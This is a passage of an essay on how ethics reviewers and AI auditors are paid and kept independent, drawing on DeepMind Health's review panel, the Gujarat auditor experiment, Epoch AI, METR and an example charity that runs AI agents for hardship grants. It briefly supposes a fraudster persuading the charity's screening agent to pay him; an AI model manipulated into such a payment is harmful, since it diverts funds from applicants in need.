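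They used this money well. A security firm, First Base Technologies, spent two weeks examining the division's systems and found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. The panel published the firm's reports, including the faults. It also asked the relevant royal colleges (professional bodies for doctors) who would be best qualified to assess the division's three clinical projects. Ergonomics consultants examined Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to possible acute kidney injury, and noticed that clinicians couldn't operate the screen while wearing surgical gloves.

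The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind Health agreed to cover the extra £9,315. Specialists paid with the company's money produced much of the detailed evidence, while the unpaid members decided what to ask and what to conclude. The members had given up their fees but still depended on the company to fund their investigations. DeepMind Health could have refused to pay the extra amount, and it deserves credit for paying it.

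#### The panel and the regulator on the same data

The hardest subject in the panel's first year was the data behind the Streams app. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, transferred identifiable information about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind so that it could test the app. The panel hired a lawyer, Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve, to say whether DeepMind Health had broken data protection law or breached confidence. He saw the unredacted documents and concluded that DeepMind Health had acted only as a "data processor", a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions. The hospital was the "data controller" and carried the main legal responsibility. He found no evidence that DeepMind Health had breached confidence or its agreements with the hospital.

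The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, announced its conclusions on 3 July 2017, two days before the panel's report came out. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says that the hospital trust failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the test. Digital Health quotes the commissioner as calling the processing "neither fair nor transparent". The regulator asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project and to commission an audit that the regulator could publish. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and considered the hospital's use of Streams lawful, but identified some improvements.

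The panel and the regulator did not contradict each other. Quartz reported that DeepMind had handled the data unlawfully, but the regulator ruled against the hospital. In a letter quoted in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the commissioner also described DeepMind as a data processor.

Even so, someone who read only the panel's report would have learned that its lawyer had cleared DeepMind Health, but little about whether the hospital had wronged 1.6 million patients. The panel criticised the original data-sharing agreement as unclear, but considered the remaining questions "matters for the Royal Free", whose conduct it had no role in reviewing, and declined to comment further.

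This was too cautious for an ethics review. Whatever the law required of a processor, the panel could have asked whether DeepMind Health should have accepted so many records without making sure that patients knew. The company came closer to answering that question. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that they had thought of their work as technology for clinicians rather than something accountable to patients, and that they "got that wrong".

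More time and different members might have helped the panel, though paying its members would not have widened its remit. At the press briefing for the first report, Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and the company had to clarify that it used none. Burbidge may have misspoken, since the report itself says that Streams did not use machine learning. More seriously, Quartz also found that after a year's work the panel had not discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free project had changed, although many critics wanted to know what it had meant to do with the data. None of the nine members specialised in data protection.

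#### Why the panel wanted to be paid

The first report says the members were unpaid "as a marker of independence", but calls the arrangement unsustainable. Some members were losing money by serving, and those whose employers would not donate their time struggled to do all the work required.

The panel considered asking a foundation to pay its members, but worried that people would wonder why a third party wanted to save DeepMind money. It also considered having the company donate to charity in return for each member's work, but this would still have excluded anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid. It preferred a modest honorarium from the company, which members could keep or pass on, provided that this came with fixed terms and more independent appointments. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* accepted the idea and set the honorarium at £6,157 a year, the standard pay of a non-executive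 director in the NHS. For nine members this would have cost £55,413, more than the panel's original budget.

Under the agreed terms reported in The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members would have to attend at least three of the four meetings a year. They would serve for one year at first, with a suggested maximum of three years, though the company might extend this. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. The panel would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything other than the annual report. The report does not say whether any member had yet received the honorarium.

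This deal was worse than it looks. The notice period was reasonable, since it let the company respond without giving it a veto, and the chair gained a voice in appointments that Suleyman had previously made alone. But the panel had wanted independent appointment as well as payment, and the company kept the final say on who was appointed. A member who hoped for a second year could have lost both the payment and the post.

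#### How it ended

In June 2018, the panel asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's ethical commitments if its leaders left or its parent company, Alphabet, overruled them. It recommended finding a way to make those commitments last. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised more clarity about the company's contracts with hospitals, but proposed nothing that would bind a new owner.

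Five months later, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the division to Google. Research Professional News reported that this meant the end of the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the company thought the panel was too focused on the UK to suit an international business. The members could protest the decision but had no right to continue.

Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, called the result "a mixed bag". He believes the panel caused several improvements, and some evidence supports this. DeepMind Health published its later contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil, as the panel had recommended, and an outside expert praised its work with patients. But the company was also answering to a regulator and a hostile press, so nobody can tell how much of the change the panel caused.

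Huppert also found that, because the panel had no confidentiality agreement, Alphabet could not tell it about matters shared only with people who had signed one. These probably included some of what the panel most needed to know, since Alphabet was about to absorb the division.

### What other advisers could do when ignored

The records of other advisory bodies are clearer about what those bodies did than about whether they paid their members. This makes them poor evidence about fees, but better evidence about what an adviser can do when an organisation doesn't want her advice.

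West Midlands Police in England has a data laboratory that analyses police records to guide decisions such as where to send resources. An ethics committee advises the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force, under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019). The committee's members come from universities, industry, charities, public bodies and policing. It has met at least quarterly since 2019, and the commissioner publishes its papers and minutes.

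Publication gives the committee some influence, because a journalist can compare its advice with what the force then does. The commissioner, who has the legal power to remove a chief constable, is also a potential ally. But neither the commissioner nor the chief constable has to follow the committee's advice. In an undated account, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner promises only "due consideration".

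The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) records that in March 2024 the chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. It is difficult to hold a police force to account without its senior officers present. Three months later, the commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) records, an official in the commissioner's office told members that the commissioner saw the committee as an increasingly important way of holding the force to account.

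*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* is a study of the committee's influence based on 26 interviews. Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee, according to *Bridging the gap*, her article about the findings. Huppert had also chaired the panel he assessed. Both know far more about their committees than an outsider would, but they were judging their own work.

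In 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned that June, which is the strongest sanction most advisers have, and Axon paused the project amid the outcry.

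The resignations attracted attention because so many members left at once over something the public could easily understand. But an adviser can resign only once, and Axon's board lost most of its critics when it might have needed them for the next proposal. The example charity has two little-known reviewers. If one quietly resigned, the director could replace her with someone more agreeable.

The eight members of Google's short-lived 2019 council were to meet four times a year, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. One quit within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Nearly 2,500 employees then petitioned Google to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her comments about trans people. Google dissolved the council and told Axios that the group could not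 function as intended "in the current environment" (*Google ends controversial AI advisory board*, 2019).

The Responsible AI Institute concludes that review bodies need binding authority over projects and a transparent way of selecting members. It is right about selection. Binding authority suits a committee that approves projects in advance, but the charity's reviewers look back at a finished quarter. Their main sanction is publication. Of these four bodies, only DeepMind Health's panel had both an explicit right to publish whatever it liked and a budget for investigating.

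### Whether to pay an honorarium

An honorarium is a small, fixed payment for someone's work, set below the market rate. The best reason to offer one is that some people couldn't serve without it. It also entitles the charity to expect all 12 days, because a reviewer who has accepted money for them can't reasonably do only four. Because the amount doesn't depend on her findings, she gains nothing directly from a favourable report.

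The charity needs to consider how much to pay. DeepMind Health's £6,157, spread over 12 days, is about £513 a day, which many professionals would consider a proper fee. Paying two reviewers at that rate would cost the charity £12,314 a year, enough for 41 heating grants of £300. At £150 a day they would cost £3,600, or 12 grants, and the welfare adviser would recover the wages she gave up. Payment may reduce a reviewer's means-tested benefits, so the charity should help any reviewer who receives them to get advice before she accepts.

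If the charity pays an honorarium, it can no longer call its reviewers unpaid, and a suspicious donor may not care that £1,800 a year is modest. The more serious objection is that the payment could make poorer reviewers less independent. A professor would hardly notice losing £1,800, but someone who has recently needed a hardship grant herself might rely on the money that enabled her to take part, and so be afraid to offend the director.

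The charity can remove most of that hold by paying each year's honorarium in advance and agreeing never to reclaim it because of her findings. If it also fixes the length of her appointment and rules out a second one, it has very little left to withdraw, and it should pay her on those terms. Paying her at the end of each quarter, or making payment depend on annual renewal, would be worse than not paying her, because she would be waiting for money while she wrote her findings.

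Any reviewer who doesn't need the honorarium should be free to refuse it or pass it on. If she directs it to another charity she helps run, she should disclose this, since she still has an interest in the money.

### Terms that make unpaid review more defensible

The charity should pay travel and other expenses promptly, in cash. DeepMind Health gave the patients who advised it Marks & Spencer vouchers, and the panel objected that this disadvantaged the poorest most. Waiting six weeks to be repaid for a train fare is also hardest on reviewers with little money.

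Reviewers also need a research budget, even if it's only £2,000 a year for a specialist who can examine the agents' logs. They should be able to spend it without the director's approval. The trustees should set it aside at the start of the year so that nobody can cut it after an uncomfortable first report.

DeepMind Health's panel found one year too short to understand a complicated organisation. It suggested three-year terms with staggered departures and no more than one extension. The example charity would do better to allow no extension, because a reviewer who cannot be reappointed has no reason to seek the charity's favour. If it had two reviewers, it could start their terms 18 months apart, so that one of them always knows the organisation.

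Management should not choose the reviewers. When the panel published its first report, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society suggested to the Science Media Centre that future members be recruited through open applications. The charity could also copy the panel's method of finding clinical experts. It could advertise the role, ask a network of local advice agencies to choose from the candidates, and have the trustees confirm the choice without the director present. The trustees should be able to dismiss a reviewer only for reasons stated in the agreement, such as breaching an applicant's privacy, and they should publish the reason.

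None of this would have saved DeepMind Health's panel, because the division it reviewed no longer existed. The charity should therefore promise that if it ends the reviews early, for any reason, the reviewers may finish their current work and publish a final report.

The right to publish should be in a deed, so that it doesn't depend on whether an unpaid reviewer has given the charity something in return. The deed also has to protect applicants, because the charity's reviewers will see bank statements, whereas DeepMind Health's panel never saw confidential patient records. Two sentences would cover most of this: "The reviewers may publish their findings without the charity's approval, after allowing it five working days to point out factual errors. They will not publish anything that could identify an applicant."

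## Reviewers paid by grants or by the organisation itself

The example charity may not find two good reviewers who will work for an honorarium. An auditor who can read agent logs might earn £500 a day elsewhere, and 24 days at that rate would cost £12,000 a year, enough for 40 heating grants. If the charity pays the fee, sceptics will say it has bought the report, and if a foundation pays, they may ask what the foundation wants in return.

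### Four powers behind a payment

Paying a reviewer does not in itself give anyone much control over them. Learner drivers in Britain pay for their driving tests, but hardly anyone thinks examiners pass bad drivers to please them. Learners can't choose the examiner, affect whether the examiner gets more work, or keep a failed test off the record.

Under an ordinary consultancy contract, the charity's director could choose the reviewer, decide whether to renew her contract, and block publication of her report. He could avoid strict candidates when choosing. The prospect of renewal influences her while she writes, since she knows he will read this report before deciding whether to hire her again. If he blocks publication, the public won't see her findings, however honest they are. Funding the review matters mainly because these powers usually come with it.

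There are five common ways to pay for a review. The table shows who tends to hold each power if nobody negotiates anything better.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the reviewer | Who decides on renewal | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client fee | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Grant to the reviewer | A funder | The funder, if the organisation agrees to let her in | The funder | The funder or the organisation, depending on what she has signed |
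| Grant to the organisation that includes the review | A funder, through the organisation | The organisation | The organisation until the grant ends, then the funder | The organisation, unless the grant requires publication |
| Pooled fund | Several organisations | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | Whoever the fund's rules name |
| Assignment by a third party | The organisation or a pool | A regulator or another outside body | The same body | The same body, if it receives the report first |

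A grant that includes money for the review is the easiest funding arrangement to misread. If a foundation gives the charity £200,000 to run its agents and earmarks £12,000 of it for reviewers, the charity can truthfully say that the foundation paid for the review, even if the charity's director picked the reviewers and decides whether they return. The foundation could fix much of this by making publication of the review a condition of the grant and asking someone other than the director to choose the reviewers.

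None of these arrangements obliges the organisation to open its records. Even a reviewer with ten years of funding would have nothing to review if the organisation stopped sending her transcripts.

### When the client pays

A client can voluntarily give up some of its powers. Pymetrics, an American company, sold software that screened job applicants by having them play short computer games. It paid Northeastern University in Boston $104,465 for an audit by a team of computer scientists. Wilson, Ghosh, Jiang and colleagues (2021) describe the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

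The team examined the company's source code and data to see whether the software was as fair as the company claimed. The main test was the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. If an employer selects 50 of every 100 men who apply, for example, it should select at least 40 of every 100 women. The team also looked for ways the company's staff could bypass the fairness checks, by accident or on purpose. The software passed, though the team found some things to improve.

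Pymetrics chose the auditors and paid for the audit, but the payment did not depend on the result. The auditors could publish whatever they found after giving the company a chance to fix serious problems. They also had university posts, so they did not need a second contract.

These were good safeguards, but they didn't cover the choice of questions, which the auditors and the company agreed in advance. The audit did not examine whether the games predicted who would be good at a job, which a rejected applicant might most want to know. Pymetrics employees also co-wrote the paper. The charity could make the same mistake by inviting reviewers to examine only its enquiry agent and not its hardship applications, where it could do the most harm.

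Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that evaluators should charge. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay a fair market rate, and the payment never depends on the outcome. Apollo also refuses any other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it does not let staff work on the evaluation of a client in which they have a financial interest.

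The ban on other money is particularly sensible. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. An auditor with only the audit fee to lose would have had less reason to keep quiet.

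Apollo's published terms don't cover renewal, and neither do the rules against outcome-based fees in California's SB 813 and the EU's Digital Services Act. Even if the charity promises a reviewer £12,000 whatever she finds, she can still lose next year's fee if it dislikes her findings. The simplest remedy is a single fixed term, as for an unpaid reviewer.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and models. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude models, so a harsh assessment could put both the fee and the partnership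 at risk.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients lose these powers comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report the results to the regulator. Factories used to choose their auditors, negotiate the price and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat.

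The researchers picked 233 of the factories at random for a new system, in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, and left the other factories as they were. Every auditor in the new system received the same fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Technicians back-checked the auditors by returning to a random sample of factories and repeating about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

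Technicians also took readings at the factories under the old system, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, while the technicians found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly when the factory had neither chosen nor paid them. This suggests that the new arrangement itself made reporting more honest, and that the old system had not simply attracted dishonest people.

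Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate figures. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors more widely in 2015.

#### Where there is no meter to read

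The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. This is a serious problem for ethics reviews because back-checks are the hardest of the three to copy.

Some of a reviewer's findings are counts that someone else can check. If she reports that 12 of the 200 rejection letters she read did not mention an appeal, a second person can reread 40 of the letters and compare results. At five minutes a letter, this would take less than three and a half hours. The charity should arrange this check, because a reviewer who expects it has a good reason to count carefully.

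Disagreements over her judgements are harder to interpret. Suppose she concludes that it is fair to count a relative's loan as income, and the second reviewer disagrees. The charity may have influenced her, or the two reviewers may have honestly reached different answers to a hard question. Paying reviewers more when they agree, much as the researchers paid auditors for accuracy, would make matters worse, because each would try to guess the other's opinion, and the safest guess would usually be the conventional one.

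A back-check would also miss what a reviewer chose not to examine, and it could easily miss softened language. It can catch an auditor who writes 140 when the meter shows 300, because the number is false, but a reviewer who calls forty wrongful rejections "an area for improvement" has written nothing false. A donor may not realise from that phrase that forty households went without help.

Random assignment and central payment should carry over better. They reduce the reviewer's motive to please the client, so they can help even where nobody could prove bias afterwards. But there is no good reason to expect anything like an 80 per cent improvement, because nobody knows how well they work without back-checks, and the charity's reviewers can only publish, whereas Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory.

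### Grants and the interests behind them

A reviewer paid by a grant doesn't depend on the charity's money, but she may depend on a funder with interests of its own. Suppose the foundation that paid for the charity's agents also pays for the review. The staff member who recommended the agents would be embarrassed to learn that the agents had wrongly rejected forty households. The foundation as a whole ought to want to know, since it is paying for a service that fails the people it meant to help. Its influence on the reviewer will therefore depend largely on which of its staff she deals with. The foundation should have her grant managed by someone who had no part in funding the agents, and agree to see her findings no earlier than the charity does.

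#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI funded a test that was then used on its own model. The test, FrontierMath, is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024 to measure the ability of AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose the funding until then, when it added an acknowledgement to its paper.

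OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, but readers could not check this. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about it.

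There is no good evidence that the money distorted Epoch's results. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10 per cent, which was embarrassing for its funder. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's December result, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and the set of problems had changed. Epoch's mistake was to accept a contract that kept the funding secret, so people who might have treated the December result with caution did not know they had reason to.

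A power to stop publication can therefore cover the arrangement as well as the findings. The charity's contract should allow either side to reveal who is paying, how much and on what terms from the day they sign it. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, a good practice to copy. The charity's reviewers should list both donations and commissions, because OpenAI's money paid for a commission, which a list of donations alone might have left out.

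#### Funders with an opinion about AI

A reviewer who wants another grant could be as tempted to exaggerate faults as to hide them, depending on the funder. A technology company's charitable foundation may hope to read that AI agents helped thousands of people in hardship, while a foundation that campaigns against automated decisions may hope to read about a scandal. Critics tend to look for bias towards favourable findings.

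AI companies may gain from public fear of AI. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says many of the industry's safety worries are sincere. But he points out that American laboratories face growing competition from cheaper models, many of them Chinese, that customers can download and run themselves. Strict safety rules might slow those competitors down. This is a reason to ask about a funder's motives, though it doesn't show that any evaluator has exaggerated a danger.

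Some donors to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) may have a financial interest in its work. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, founded it to promote outside audits of AI companies. It had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, which runs the AIUC certification scheme for AI agents and would probably win more business if audits became normal. Others are employees of leading AI companies, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right, but many such employees also own shares in their companies.

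AVERI mainly argues for audits and helps design them, so its donors' interests matter more for the policies it recommends than for a verdict about any particular company. Its arguments are public, so readers can test them without trusting anyone. A reviewer's account of confidential transcripts requires much more trust, so the reviewer's funding deserves closer attention.

#### METR's rules

METR takes no fees or donations from AI companies. Its income comes mainly from other donations, with a small part from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.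 That limit was far too high, because losing even a fifth of its income could force a small organisation to dismiss staff.

The present rule still does not cover investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took part. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs Tallinn's money. Dustin Moskovitz, another investor in that round, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. These men may since have sold or given away their shares. Tallinn and Moskovitz have also spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI, so it is unclear which way their interests would push a reviewer. METR and Epoch should ask large donors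 about their shareholdings and publish the answers.

METR at least has many donors. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An organisation with several years' money from a dozen sources can risk displeasing one of them. A reviewer whose only grant is about to end is in a weaker position, especially if the funder has yet to decide on renewal. The charity's reviewers would be safer with one three-year grant than with three annual grants of the same total value.

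METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models. The companies also give it free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. Barnes acknowledged that free access was a conflicting incentive. If a company withdrew free access, METR could buy tokens for a public model, but it would still need the company's permission to examine an unreleased one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and is unusually open about how the companies' participation affected what it published. No company could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its confidential information. METR also let the companies remove confidential details, and objected only when it thought the removal was important enough. It sometimes left out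 an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

It took no payment for any of this. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. A grant can remove a client's power over a reviewer's income, but the reviewer also needs a written right to see the records and to tell the public if the client withdraws.

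### Competition, licensing and assignment

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, proposes that governments license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and let AI companies choose among them. Governments would set the safety results companies must achieve, and the auditors would work out how to test for them. Companies could join voluntarily in return for some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023. Supporters hope auditors will compete to invent better tests.

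Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects auditors to compete on speed and low cost. A company that has to pass an audit before releasing a product will prefer the auditor who works fastest and asks for the fewest changes. A more thorough auditor would lose customers and eventually have to lower her standards or close.

Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid them to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency refused to give its safest rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but their penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival, while turning away customers would have hurt them immediately. He adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, because they would get more useful features while other people bore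 part of the risk.

Freedman agrees that auditors who depend on large laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff", as he told CNBC. He considers government oversight the answer, because a licensed auditor that failed to secure the required results could lose its licence, so carelessness to keep one client would put its whole business at risk.

This would work only if the government noticed the carelessness in time. Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's approval to work and could lose it, yet under the old system they failed to report most breaches of the particulate limit. The regulator could not withdraw approval for false readings it did not know about. Scholl's argument is therefore stronger as long as companies choose their auditors and nobody regularly repeats the tests.

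His argument against assigning auditors at random is less persuasive. He says it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods, but auditors could compete on accuracy instead of for clients. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, they could earn more by being accurate, and a government could similarly give more work to auditors whose findings held up when checked. This would be difficult for AI safety, where a missed danger may not show for years. Even so, auditors would have to persuade the body that checked them instead of the companies they audited.

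#### California's proposals

California may try something similar. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency and a panel of four outside experts, including Hadfield. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the report's title as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The recommendations would make independent testing compulsory for large AI developers, going beyond SB 813's voluntary framework. Random Lengths News reports that testing would continue through training, development and deployment.

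The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. If the legislature accepted both ideas, AI companies would keep paying their auditors but no longer choose them, so they would lose most of their influence over which auditors get more work. Auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, so a company couldn't hide a bad result from the state, although it might still keep parts of it from the public.

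Assignment is the most valuable of these ideas, but the panel asked the state only to consider it. Without it, the plan would remain open to Scholl's objection, since companies would have to buy an audit but could still shop around for an auditor. Another proposal would fund public computing facilities through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. This is a poor way to raise the money, because a company that bought a cheaper, less thorough audit would also pay a smaller surcharge.

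The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December. The recommendations concern only catastrophic risks, which California law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the state would not assign anyone to review a hardship fund.

#### A pool without a government

Organisations could pool the money for reviews themselves. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

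This would stop any one company from punishing an assessor by withholding her fee. It would do less about interests that the companies share, since all the contributors might decide that the fund was too expensive if the assessors were strict with everyone. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The fund would be more independent if companies had to commit their contributions for several years and could not get them back by leaving.

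### What the example charity can afford

The charity could set up a much smaller pool with four others that use AI agents. If each needs 24 reviewer days a year, the five charities need 120 days, which would cost £30,000 at £250 a day. Ten days of back-checks would add £2,500, and administration another £2,500. Each charity would pay £7,000 a year, as much as about 23 heating grants. That is a lot for a hardship fund, but much less than the £12,000 it would pay two reviewers at £500 a day.

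A local association of charities could hold the money and keep a list of perhaps a dozen suitable people, including some who know about debt and benefits and some who can read agent logs. It would draw two names by lot for each charity, one from each group, and a charity could reject a name only by stating a conflict of interest. The reviewers would serve a single three-year term. To check their work, someone could spend two days a year at each charity rereading about 180 transcripts, at five minutes each, and comparing the results with the reviewers' notes.

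The charities should commit for three years and pay each year in advance. Otherwise, a charity that disliked its first report could leave and stop paying. The association will also want to keep its members happy, so its rules should give it no role in editing or approving reports.

If the charity can't find partners, it can pay for its own review and give up its other powers over the reviewers. Two reviewers at £250 a day would cost £6,000 a year. The charity could ask local advice agencies to suggest six candidates, check them for conflicts of interest and draw two by lot in front of the trustees. It could then deposit the year's fees with a solicitor, instructed to pay each reviewer when she delivers her quarterly report, whatever its findings. The charity would still decide whether reviews continue after three years, but reviewers limited to a single term would have no personal stake in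 that decision.

A charity that cannot spare even £6,000 could join a ring of three, in which the first charity's staff review the second, the second's review the third, and the third's review the first. This takes only staff time, and it is better than two charities reviewing each other because no charity reviews its own reviewer, so none can directly return a favourable report. It is still the weakest of these options, because managers in the same town may know each other, apply to the same foundations and hope to work together. The ring should therefore bring in at least one outsider to repeat some of the checks.

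## What a quarterly review of AI agents can verify

The example charity's two reviewers have about 45 hours a quarter to examine 12,000 tasks. They can answer some questions completely and estimate the answers to others, but they can't answer several of the questions that donors care about most. The reviewers and trustees should agree which questions belong in each group before anyone opens a transcript, because otherwise a donor may take "we found no problems" as an answer to all of them.

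### Three groups of claims

A short review can settle a claim about a document or a date. If the charity says it has a written appeals policy, a reviewer can ask for it and read it in ten minutes. If it says it answers complaints within ten working days and it received 40 in the quarter, she can check the dates of all 40 complaints and replies in about an hour. If every rejection letter should contain the same sentence about appeals, a simple text search can check all of them, and she can read the few that lack it.

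A keyword search works only for fixed wording. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for agents' refusals that used words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". It missed some clear refusals because the models phrased them in so many ways. Similarly, an agent that writes each letter afresh might describe an appeal as "asking us to look again", which a search for "appeal" would miss.

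Other claims are about how often something happens, which reviewers can estimate from a sample. The most useful estimate is the share of tasks with a material fault, meaning an error or breach serious enough to change how a person was treated or what a reader would conclude. A text search can't find these faults, because someone has to read the bank statement, for example, and judge whether the agent understood it.

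The review cannot establish that no applicant came to serious harm, that the agents are safe, or that next quarter will be like this one. To rule out serious harm, the reviewers would have to catch any rare disaster among 12,000 tasks and learn what happened to each applicant afterwards. To show that the agents are safe, they would also have to know how the agents would behave in situations that never arose, such as a fraudster persuading the screening agent to pay him. By next quarter, the model, the staff's instructions and the applicants may all have changed.

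When time is short, it is better to narrow the question than to give a weak answer to a broad one. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. The AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

### Reading 300 tasks out of 12,000

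If the charity's reviewers spend 30 of their 45 hours reading transcripts, at six minutes each, they will read 300. They need to pick these at random from a numbered list of the quarter's tasks, so that each task has the same 1-in-40 chance of being selected. If a manager picks the transcripts, none of the following arithmetic applies.

Say they find no material fault. Some of the 11,700 tasks they did not read may still be faulty, so they need to know how high the fault rate could be before a clean sample becomes hard to believe. If a fraction p of all tasks is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen task is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 are all sound is (1 − p)^300. At a fault rate of 5 per cent, that chance is about one in five million, so the reviewers can dismiss 5 per cent. At half a per cent it is 22 per cent, so they can't dismiss that. By convention, statisticians draw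 the line where the chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so 300p is about 3 and p is about 1 per cent.

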